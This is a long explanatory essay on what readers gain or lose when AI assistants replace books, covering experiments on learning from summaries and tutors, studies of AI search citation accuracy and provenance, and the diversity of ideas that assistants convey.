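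The evidence used so far can't detect this. The time diaries leave out reading for school and work, and sales don't show whether anyone reads the books. If a school buys thirty copies of a novel, they count as thirty sales whether or not the pupils open them. The Association of American Publishers (2026) reports that revenue from school and college materials rose 3.2% in the first quarter of 2026, to $509.7 million. That shows teachers and colleges are still choosing books and courseware, but not whether students read them.

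In *Reader Bot*, the linguist Naomi Baron asks how much people's motivation to read for themselves might shrink once they can avoid it, but she has no firm answer. *Bots Put the Kibosh on Books* (Marx, 2026) notes that she often hedges her conclusions because scholars have only begun to study how AI takes over reading. Reliable counts of how many students have replaced an assigned book with a summary are also scarce.

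Counting the students who read AI summaries in place of books is hard. Students may also read a summary before a difficult text to make it easier, or afterwards to revise, and a survey that asks only whether they use AI to summarise their reading would not separate these uses. Researchers would also need to know what students did before AI summaries were available, since students were skipping assigned reading long before 2022.

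In a hypothetical class of 30 assigned *Middlemarch* before ChatGPT, 12 students read the novel, 10 read a study guide and 8 read nothing. Now 8 read the novel, 20 read an AI summary and 2 read nothing. A survey showing that two-thirds of the class rely on AI summaries would make the novel's loss look larger than it is. The novel has lost 4 of its 12 readers, and 6 students who would once have read nothing now know roughly what happens in it.

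## Do people learn as much from an assistant as from reading?

A student who reads a summary of *Middlemarch* misses most of the novel. It is less obvious what people lose when they ask an assistant to explain a subject instead of reading a book about it, because they may not learn much from the book either.

### Who does the work of understanding

Matuschak, who develops new kinds of online book, argued in *Why books donʼt work* (2019) that explanatory nonfiction conveys far less than readers suppose. His examples are popular works such as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which take six to nine hours to read. When one of them comes up in conversation, he can outline the main claims, but when faced with a basic question he often finds that he never understood the idea. He suspects that most readers are in the same position and don't notice.

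He blames the form of books, which present sentences in order as if people absorbed knowledge by reading them. Readers who learn a great deal also ask what a passage conflicts with, check whether they followed it and decide when to go back. Psychologists call this monitoring of one's own thinking metacognition. Many adults do it badly, and it is hardest when the subject is new. Textbooks help by setting exercises, but readers still have to choose among them and work out what to do when they get stuck. A course takes over more of the planning and checking, which may be why people pay for courses when they could just buy the textbook.

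By this reasoning, an assistant could teach better than a book. In a later note, Matuschak theorises that only a medium that responds to the learner can support metacognition. An assistant responds, but somebody has to tell it to test the user's understanding. A user who asks how inflation works, reads four paragraphs and closes the window has done the same thing as someone reading a book, but has read less.

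Matuschak found no formal study of how much people take from whole books, so he argues from experience. In *Why books work*, Bernoff replied that only "lazy, boring books" fail. He argued that readers keep many ideas they can't recite, and that a technique may come back to them when they need it.

Researchers can partly test this by asking people to recall a text unaided and then asking them specific questions about it. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues did both in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, with English teenagers who had studied a 385-word history passage three days earlier. Pupils who had taken notes could write down only about 5 of its 50 ideas without prompting, but they scored 10.8 out of 20 on factual questions, where guessing would have earned about 2.5. Bernoff is right that people keep more than they can recite, but these pupils still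 lost nearly half the marks on a short passage.

Both sides agree that people learn by working on the material. Matuschak wants to relieve readers of planning and self-checking so they can give more attention to the ideas. Defenders of reading answer that people come to understand the material by planning and checking for themselves, so a tool that does this for them will leave them understanding less.

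### Learning a topic from ChatGPT or from Google

Melumad, a professor of marketing, argues in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that people learn through effort. She and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants, according to a summary of *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In most of them, participants were randomly assigned to learn about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, from either an assistant like ChatGPT or ordinary Google results. They had no time limit, and afterward they wrote advice on the topic to a friend.

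People who had used the assistant felt that they had learned less. They put less effort into writing advice on the topic, and their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, 1,501 other people who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic rated the assistant users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

To test whether people learned less from ChatGPT because it showed them less varied information than Google did, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, and the gap remained. It also remained when everyone used Google but only some saw an AI Overview instead of the usual links. In another experiment, the assistant included live web links with its summary, but people who had read the summary weren't motivated to open them and still learned less than those who used standard Google.

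These experiments measure the advice participants write, which depends on effort as well as knowledge. Someone who learned as much but cared less would also write shorter, blander advice. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that participants received the same pay however good their advice was, although the result held for topics that mattered to them personally.

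Melumad attributes the gap to "friction", the work of opening links, interpreting them and putting the information together. A good gardening handbook also removes much of that friction, because its author has already chosen and ordered the facts. If friction explains the whole gap, people might learn less from the handbook than from a web search, which few defenders of books would accept. The experiments didn't include a book, so they didn't test this.

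### Studying a text with help

Kreijkes and colleagues had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 study two passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Each pupil studied one passage with a chatbot. For the other passage, some pupils only took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each passage, and nobody told them there would be a test three days later.

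The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.2 SD would lift a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile. Among the 344 pupils in the analysis, those who took notes scored higher than they had with the chatbot alone, by 0.44 SD on factual questions, 0.38 on questions that required connecting ideas and 0.21 on unaided recall. Using the chatbot and taking notes gave a much smaller advantage over the chatbot alone, 0.13 SD on factual questions and 0.14 on connecting ideas, and none on unaided recall.

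The pupils who tried the chatbot and notes separately thought the chatbot had helped them more, and 42% preferred it, while 27% preferred notes. Matuschak would expect learners to misjudge their learning in this way, although Melumad's participants sensed that they had learned less. Half of the reasons pupils gave for preferring the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes were that it did the work for them.

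The experiment compared the assistant with a strong alternative, since note-taking is a well-tested way to study and many people read without taking notes. Every pupil also had the passage, and no group only read it. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was far weaker than today's models.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory spent 25 minutes on seven pages of an introductory economics textbook, then took a multiple-choice test without the textbook. One group only read the pages. A second could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could question it only after ten minutes of reading.

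Students with a tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook. The gain was 0.34 SD for students with constant access to the tutor and 0.13 SD for those who had to wait ten minutes for it, though the smaller gain could have been chance. The difference between these two groups is only marginally significant. The researchers had expected the delay to help, because students would have to read first. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while those with constant access started slowly and asked more as they went on.

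Together, the English and German experiments suggest that students learn most from a text when they take notes, somewhat less with an assistant, and least when they only read. But no experiment here compared all three. Fischer and colleagues also didn't let their students take notes or highlight, so the textbook group could do little except read.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment closer to how students really work. The 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received an introductory text of roughly 1,300 words and could use the web. Half could also use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about 70% of those did.

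Nobody could use AI in the tests. Students who had been allowed AI earlier scored 63.5% on the first test, compared with 56.3% for the others, a gain of 0.28 SD. That test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, and their essays, written without help, scored 0.24 SD higher. The essays are stronger evidence, because students had to relate ideas and support an argument from memory.

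This seems to contradict Melumad and Yun, but the two studies had different designs. Melumad and Yun's participants used either the assistant or Google and could stop whenever they liked. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups 35 minutes, paid them according to performance, and let one group use AI in addition to the other resources. Students with AI spent a little less time writing and a little more reading and searching. People probably learn less if they use an assistant mainly to finish sooner, but they can learn more if they spend the same time on the subject.

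How students used the AI mattered too. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to class 61% of AI users as working with the assistant, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and 9% as having it do the work for them. The latter group submitted good essays at first, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students without AI. That 9% is only about seven people, and because they chose to work that way, they might have learned less with any tool.

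Summaries may suit some readers better than others. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people understood an interactive AI summary better than a plain-language summary written by a person, though the AI version was more than a quarter shorter. But Indian Printer and Publisher, a trade magazine, reports that in a randomized study of 195 people, AI summaries helped some weaker readers and reduced comprehension among stronger ones, apparently by leaving out details. That would make sense if strong readers already get more from the full text than any summary contains.

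### The tutoring trials

In these experiments, the assistant helped people with a text or a topic for less than an hour. In the longer trials of 2026, learners used assistants for weeks or years, usually in mathematics, and researchers compared the assistants with ordinary lessons. Those trials are therefore most relevant to books that teach a skill in order, with practice.

People can learn very well through conversation with an AI tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, to an hour with a human tutor, an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, or no tutoring. Students gained about as much from the AI tutors, taken together, as from the human ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools, Google's model drafted each message and a human tutor checked it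 before sending. Pupils tutored this way did at least as well as those tutored by humans alone.

The large trials tested whether such conversations happen in ordinary teaching, and whether they help:

- **Sierra Leone.** *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Google's researchers trained all the teachers and asked half of them to build two lessons a week around Gemini for eight weeks.
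- **Tennessee.** Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools for two years. Struggling pupils in some grades practised on the website Khan Academy, where they could question its AI tutor, Khanmigo.
- **Chile.** Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built an assistant for an undergraduate econometrics course. He encouraged some students to use it, and later sent some students advice on how to use it as a tutor.

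| Trial | What the learners received | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | lessons planned around Gemini | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | an optional tutor beside online exercises | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Chile | encouragement to use the assistant | no gain |
| Chile | advice on using it as a tutor | +0.22 SD |

Google describes the Sierra Leone gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies pupils in poorer countries typically gain about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year, so a modest effect amounts to a lot of schooling. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and marked the tests.

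The Tennessee gains were small, and Oreopoulos and Low find that they match what pupils get from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the tutor may have added nothing. Pupils in the comparison group also used other practice software, which made this trial a harder test than the one in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce.

Like the Chilean trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains among university students, in this case from assistants that instructors designed for their own classes. Some explained course material and answered questions about deadlines, while others coached students through problems without giving away the answer.

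### What separates the gains from the losses

On average, studies favour assistants. *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that all found positive effects on achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of learning aids built on language models and finds a mean gain of 0.53 SD, but the results vary so much that the next such trial could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 SD to a gain of 1.88 SD. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

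An assistant that just gives answers can harm learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. Students whose version gave only tutor-style guidance did not do worse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found similar harm in short experiments. In one, people could use GPT-5 for five reading-comprehension problems but not for the next three, while a comparison group did all eight without it.

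In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2% gave direct solutions. That may have helped, but Khanmigo also withholds answers and produced little gain. The undergraduates in the German and American laboratory studies learned more with assistants that had no such rule. Withholding answers probably protects people who would otherwise copy them, but it doesn't make anyone think about the problem.

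Whether pupils use the tutor at all seems to matter more. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were one-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme, which pupils used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the intended hour.

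Matuschak's complaint about books also applies to these tutors. A tutor that waits for questions leaves pupils to notice their confusion, put it into words and decide to ask for help, and he says most readers can't do this metacognitive work well. Khan Academy seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it redesigned Khanmigo in 2026 to start automatically during practice.

The Sierra Leone teachers took over that work. They set each lesson's aims, wrote the opening questions, put pupils in pairs with Gemini and led a discussion afterwards. Pupils and Gemini exchanged about 130 messages per pupil in those classes. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini and how much from the tablets, the work in pairs and the planning, and Google's researchers stress that the teachers were essential. But teachers were also present at the Tennessee sessions, so supervision alone isn't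 enough. The Sierra Leone lessons depended on talking with the assistant, while pupils in Tennessee could finish the exercises without it.

Adults may need much less support. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes the Chilean advice as three emails before the final exam. The emails suggested prompts that told the assistant to go step by step, set practice questions and look for mistakes in the student's reasoning. The gains were mostly in the open-response part of the exam. If three emails can have that effect, many students must either not have known how to study with an assistant or not have thought of doing so.

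Assistants also help some learners more than others, but the trials differ on which ones. Pupils in Sierra Leone who started with better mathematics gained more, and Google's researchers suspect that weak reading held some pupils back. In Berlin, the gains went mainly to students who knew less economics at the start, and to those who said they procrastinated less and were less easily distracted. Using a chatbot requires reading and writing, so it may do much less for people who struggle to read than for people who lack knowledge of a subject but have good study habits.

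### What the tests measured

Melumad recommends assistants for people who only want to find a fact, which doesn't require them to learn about a topic. Her finding concerns what people can do with a topic after learning about it.

Most of the evidence on learning comes from tests taken soon after studying. Assistants often raise those scores, including in the comparison with reading a textbook excerpt alone. There is much less evidence on how much people remember later. The English pupils took their test after three days and the American undergraduates after a week. The undergraduates kept about three-quarters of their initial gain, measured in standard deviations, but a week is short for anyone who hopes to use what they learned a year later. *The calculator analogy* notes that there are no long-term studies of learners yet.

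The ability to explain or argue matters most for comparing assistants with serious nonfiction, and the evidence on it is mixed. The undergraduates' unaided essays and the Chilean open-response answers improved, but Melumad and Yun's participants wrote worse advice, and the English pupils were worse at connecting ideas after using an assistant than after taking notes. Results with the assistant were better when students also had the text or had been told how to study with it.

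None of these experiments measured the effect of reading a whole book. The longest text was the seven-page textbook excerpt. The English passages were about 385 words, and a 90,000-word book is more than 200 times as long. A book also develops its argument over weeks of reading and returns to its examples, and readers have to remember early chapters. Because readers of longer texts have more chances to connect ideas but also more time to forget them, results from short texts may overstate or understate how much people learn from a book.

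Researchers comparing assistants with books would have to decide what to hold equal. Suppose a reader spends eight hours on a book containing 500 ideas and remembers 50. Someone else spends 15 minutes asking an assistant about the book, learns 20 of its ideas and remembers 8. The assistant's user has gained 32 ideas an hour and the reader about 6, but the reader remembers about six times as many in total. To find out which medium teaches better, researchers would have to give both people eight hours, perhaps with the assistant setting questions and returning to old material, and ask them months later to explain and defend the book's argument. To find out what happens when people swap books for assistants, researchers should let them stop when they like and record what they do with the time they save.

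## Can readers tell where an assistant's answer came from?

A reader who gets a wrong idea from a book can often trace the error by looking up who wrote the book, when, and what the writer relied on. The record of these facts is called provenance. It lets someone who doubts a statement check it, or at least work out who is responsible, though it doesn't make the statement true.

### What a book records

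A book's title page has the names of the author and publisher, and the date and edition are usually on the back of that page. Much serious nonfiction also has notes. Libraries keep copies, which neither the author nor the publisher can alter.

Checking a book's sources can expose a mistake that everyone involved in making the book missed. In *Outrages* (2019), Naomi Wolf wrote that Victorian courts had executed several dozen men for sodomy. Because she had named her cases, the broadcaster Matthew Sweet could look up the court records before interviewing her for the BBC. He found that "death recorded", which Wolf had taken to mean an execution, meant that the judge had refrained from passing a death sentence. He told her so on air, and her American publisher later cancelled its edition.

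An assistant's answer gives readers much less information about its origin and history than a web page does. A web page usually has a responsible owner and often an author and a date. The owner can rewrite or delete it, but Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles and the Internet Archive saves copies of many other pages, which partly makes up for this.

| | Book | Web page | Assistant's answer |
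|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | a named author and publisher | a site, often a named author | the company that runs the assistant |
| When it was written | date and edition | often a date | the date of the conversation |
| Where the facts came from | notes, in much nonfiction | links, if the writer added them | links after a search, otherwise nothing |
| Same words for every reader | yes, within an edition | until someone edits it | no |
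| Copies that others can consult | libraries | web archives, for many pages | only what users save or share |

### Answers with no recorded source

When an assistant answers from memory, even its developer can't normally tell which book a particular fact came from, because training combines the effects of millions of texts in the same weights. If a user asks for the source, the model can only predict likely words, as it does for everything else. Those words usually name a real book if the fact is well known, but they can name a book that doesn't exist if the fact is obscure.

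On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The list gave the invented books plausible plots and credited them to real authors. It listed *Tidewater Dreams* as a novel by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* as one by Andy Weir. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had compiled the list with an AI tool and admitted that he hadn't checked it. King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, had supplied the supplement containing the list, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it too.

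The invented books looked convincing because a model that has learned from hundreds of descriptions of Allende's novels can easily describe one more. But people could trace the mistake because the list was printed under a newspaper's name and a date. Within days, reporters had followed it back to the syndicator and then to Buscaglia. Someone who gets the same list from a chatbot at home has only the titles to work from.

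Some of those people then go to a library. Sarah Falls, of the Library of Virginia, estimated in Scientific American in 2025 that chatbots had written about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email. Some of the questions asked for books or documents that didn't exist. A librarian can search a few catalogues and be fairly sure that a book was never published, but it is much harder to prove that an unpublished letter doesn't exist, because it might be in a box that nobody has listed.

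Researchers have the same problem with academic papers. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 31 of 75 researchers who use AI said they came across invented references often or very often, and 13 of 75 admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. These groups are small, and people probably underreport citing papers they haven't read.

An assistant that searches a catalogue before recommending a book should invent fewer titles, but assistants don't always search when they need to. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that Wired asked several assistants about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, after the United States seized him in January 2026, and some gave wildly inaccurate answers. One denied that the capture had happened, as one would expect from a model relying on training data from before the event.

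### Citations that don't match the sentence

AI search links to its sources, so readers can see them, but the linked page may not contain what the assistant wrote.

In February 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, tested whether AI search tools could name the source of a quotation. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the top three results.

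The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and expressed doubt about only 15 answers. Across 200 prompts, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Some tools linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original articles. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee better results. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had such a deal with OpenAI.

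Few people use an assistant this way, and the test was designed to favour Google. But it directly measured whether the tools could identify a text's source, because that was their only task.

Later that year the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer ordinary questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% had significant problems with sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

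Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. If the journalists assessed equal numbers of answers from all four, the other three averaged about 17%. ASIS also notes that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC test published in February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's own questions, since the overall figure was 45%.

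Those rates describe products from 2025. Three larger tests from 2026 give a more recent picture, though their results are far apart.

| Test | Questions | What the researchers compared | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | trending Google searches | each claim with all the pages the AI Overview cited | 11.0% |
| Seo and colleagues | questions from specialist forums | each sentence with the page it cited | 30.6% |
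| Agnoli and colleagues | health questions | each cited statement with the pages cited for it | about 43% |

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They used a language model to break these into 98,020 claims and look for each claim in the cited pages. The pages contradicted the claim, or one another, in 4.1% of cases. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described it as looping around the Moon without entering orbit. Another 7.0% of the claims did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Some of those may have come from videos and social media posts, which they left out.

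In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They used a language model to score how faithfully each sentence with a citation reflected its source. Most citations were either fully supported by the cited page or had no basis in it, with few cases in between.

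The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. GPT-5's rate was 42.3%, but it drew 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, while the Haiku model drew nearly a third of its citations from blogs. Users therefore had to choose between more accurate citations and more official sources. Models from the same company behaved much alike, which suggests that the search system behind a model affects citations more than the model does. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may already be out of date.

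In the most recent test, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection OpenAI published with doctors' criteria for a good answer. A program that checks claims against documents classified 47.1% of the statements it could test as supported by the cited pages. The program was stricter than human readers, so the researchers corrected the figure to 56.7%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%.

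An average overview in that test had about seven statements. One was a heading or a conversational remark, one or two were facts without a citation, and three or four were statements the program could test. A reader who opened the pages cited for those three or four would have found support for about two of them.

The gap between 11% and 43% reflects the questions and the counting as much as the quality of the answers. More than a third of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were about sport, where many claims are scores and dates, while the health questions were long, with a median of 31 words. But difficulty probably explains only part of the gap, because the support rate in the health test fell by only six percentage points between the simplest and the most complex questions. The counting rule may matter more. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited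 in the overview contained it, and a typical overview cited eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for each statement, so their figure is closer to what a reader would find by clicking the link beside a sentence, though it applies only to health.

### Whether the link is the source

Agnoli and colleagues also used the doctors' criteria to score the answers for accuracy and completeness. They expected better-supported answers to score higher, but found no relationship overall. Overviews without citations did about as well as the rest, earning 40.4% of the available points compared with 39.2%. For short, simple questions, better-supported answers scored higher, but the correlation was very weak.

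One explanation is that the model writes the answer largely from memory and the system then looks for pages that agree with it. If so, a reader who follows a citation won't find out where the statement came from, even when the page supports it. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't have the same model's answers without a search. The model may also have learned the same facts in training from the pages it cites.

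The studies disagree about the quality of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility and found that those cited by AI Overviews scored higher than those on the first page of ordinary results. In the health test, the cited pages did slightly worse than Google's top five results on four of six measures, such as whether a page disclosed its funding. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on government agencies and academic hospitals.

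Some of the sources that AI assistants cite appear to be AI-generated themselves. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that detection software classed about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines as AI-generated, with the highest share on questions about the environment. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, this figure covers 19,154 pages, and more than a quarter of the links were inaccessible, removed or not text. Detection software makes mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, the facts on about one in six of the pages checked may have come from a model's memory, and a reader who follows the link may still not learn where they came from.

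### The same question tomorrow

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 of the questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated rules as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answer itself was inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

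If an assistant gives a wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday, the person who asked on Sunday has no way of knowing that the answer has changed. This would be less of a problem if both answers left a record. When an encyclopaedia corrects an entry, anybody can compare the old edition with the new one. But once a company retires a model, nobody can ask it again to see what it would have answered.

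The citations also change when someone repeats a query. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that research on citation accuracy ignores this variation and treats each answer as a fixed observation. If an assistant cites a particular page 60% of the time, two colleagues who ask the same question will both see that page in only 36% of cases. In 48% of cases only one of them will see it, and they could easily conclude that they had asked different questions.

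The Tow Center warned that anyone who repeated its queries would probably get different outputs. This variation matters more for its figures on individual publishers, which are based on ten excerpts each, than for an average over 98,020 claims, where chance differences mostly cancel out.

### Checking a book takes work too

Readers can see who wrote and published a book, but most publishers leave the fact-checking to the author, and many authors can't afford to hire a fact-checker. Probably only a small minority of readers use a book's notes. Even people who work with references often don't check them. In the *GhostCite* survey, 39 of 94 authors said they copy citation details into their papers without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

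Following a note can also be slow. A reader who doubts a claim in a popular history may find that the note cites a 1974 monograph, and that the nearest copy is in a university library an hour away. Sweet could check Wolf's cases quickly because the court records were online. Checking a link in an assistant's answer takes a minute or two.

In half an hour, a sceptical reader could check 15 of an assistant's claims at two minutes a link, but only one claim from a book if it takes 30 minutes to find the cited work and then the page. If the links support 57% of the assistant's claims, the rate Agnoli and colleagues estimated, the reader will find support for eight or nine and know which six or seven to doubt. A working link that doesn't support its claim is therefore still useful to a reader who opens it.

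Knowing where information comes from also doesn't stop people believing a bad source. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and tried them on assistants and search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and passed them on uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. When a search engine links to a propaganda site, the user can see where the information comes from but still has to recognise the site as propaganda.

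### What people do with the links

Hardly anyone opens the sources an assistant cites. Pew Research Center collected the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that only 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the overview cited. According to PPC Land, Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Some of those users will have ignored the overview or wanted a fact too trivial to check.

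People describe themselves as more diligent about clicking through to sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click the links. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports on an Ipsos survey of people in the UK for a study by the Association of Online Publishers. In it, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, against 34% for a search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. Publishers have a stake in these results, and the questions were hypothetical. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette.

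Laboratory studies fall in between. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but participants hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high, even with assistants whose references were less accurate. People tend to be more careful in a study than at home, so they probably click on fewer than 12% of references in everyday use.

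Regular use seems to reduce checking further. In the Ipsos survey, about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search there without going to another site, compared with almost 40% of those who used it daily. About a third of users saw no need to click on a source they completely distrusted, and the same share saw no need to click on one they completely trusted. A well-known name beside a sentence can therefore discourage readers from clicking through to check whether the sentence is accurate.

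*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who found that adding sources to AI answers made people more confident and seemed to make the answers more credible. People who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on it too much. Sources may therefore mislead readers who see them but don't check them.

People who check a chatbot's answers often use websites other than the ones it links to. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot and could consult the chatbot's links or any other website. Of the participants, 82 checked outside websites for all six questions and 63 checked them for none. Few were in between, which suggests that checking depends more on the person than on the question. More participants opened zero chatbot links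 than any other number. Many careful users seem to prefer finding their own sources, which protects them from a bad citation but loses most of the time the link would have saved.

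## Do assistants narrow the range of what people learn?

People who check an assistant's answer on other websites may come across explanations that the assistant left out. Most people don't check, so what they learn about a subject depends on how much of it the answer covers. Researchers use the term epistemic diversity for the range of distinct claims, explanations or valid answers that a system or population draws on.

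### One person's range and everybody's

An assistant can expose each person to a wider range of ideas while narrowing the range that people know collectively. Suppose historians have ten equally good explanations for the fall of an empire, and ten books each argue for a different one. If 1,000 people each read one of the books, with 100 readers per book, each person learns one explanation, but together they know all ten.

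Now suppose they ask an assistant instead, and it gives everyone the same three explanations. Each person knows three times as many as before, but if new evidence ruled out those three, nobody would have an alternative ready. A simple formula measures the population's range:

*effective number of explanations = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)*

An explanation's share is its fraction of everything that people have learned. With the books, each of the ten explanations has a share of 0.1, so the squared shares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. With the assistant, three explanations each have a share of one-third, so the squared shares add up to one-third and the effective number is 3.

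| What the 1,000 people do | Explanations each person knows | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| read ten books, evenly spread | 1 | 10 |
| half read books, half ask the assistant | 1 or 3 | 4.3 |
| all ask the assistant and get the same three | 3 | 3 |
| all ask the assistant and each gets a random three | 3 | about 10 |

When half the people switch, at least 50 people still know each explanation, but the effective number of explanations falls by more than half because everyone who switched learns the same three from the assistant. When the assistant instead gives each person three at random, the population loses nothing. Variation between answers is an advantage here, although it makes it harder to trace a claim or argue over a common text. The effect of real assistants therefore depends on how much their answers to different people overlap.

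### Measuring the range of answers

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025, including OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which anyone can download. They put 155 topics to the models, each in 200 ways, such as asking for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses. Some topics were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and many were events or public figures from 12 countries.

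Another language model then broke the responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers counted the effective number of distinct claims with a formula that ecologists use for species:

*effective number = exp(−sum of each share × its natural logarithm)*

This formula matches the simpler one when all the shares are equal, but it gives more weight to rare claims. In the invented case where half the people switch to the assistant, the result is 5.5 instead of 4.3.

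| Where the claims came from | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| average model, from memory | 940 |
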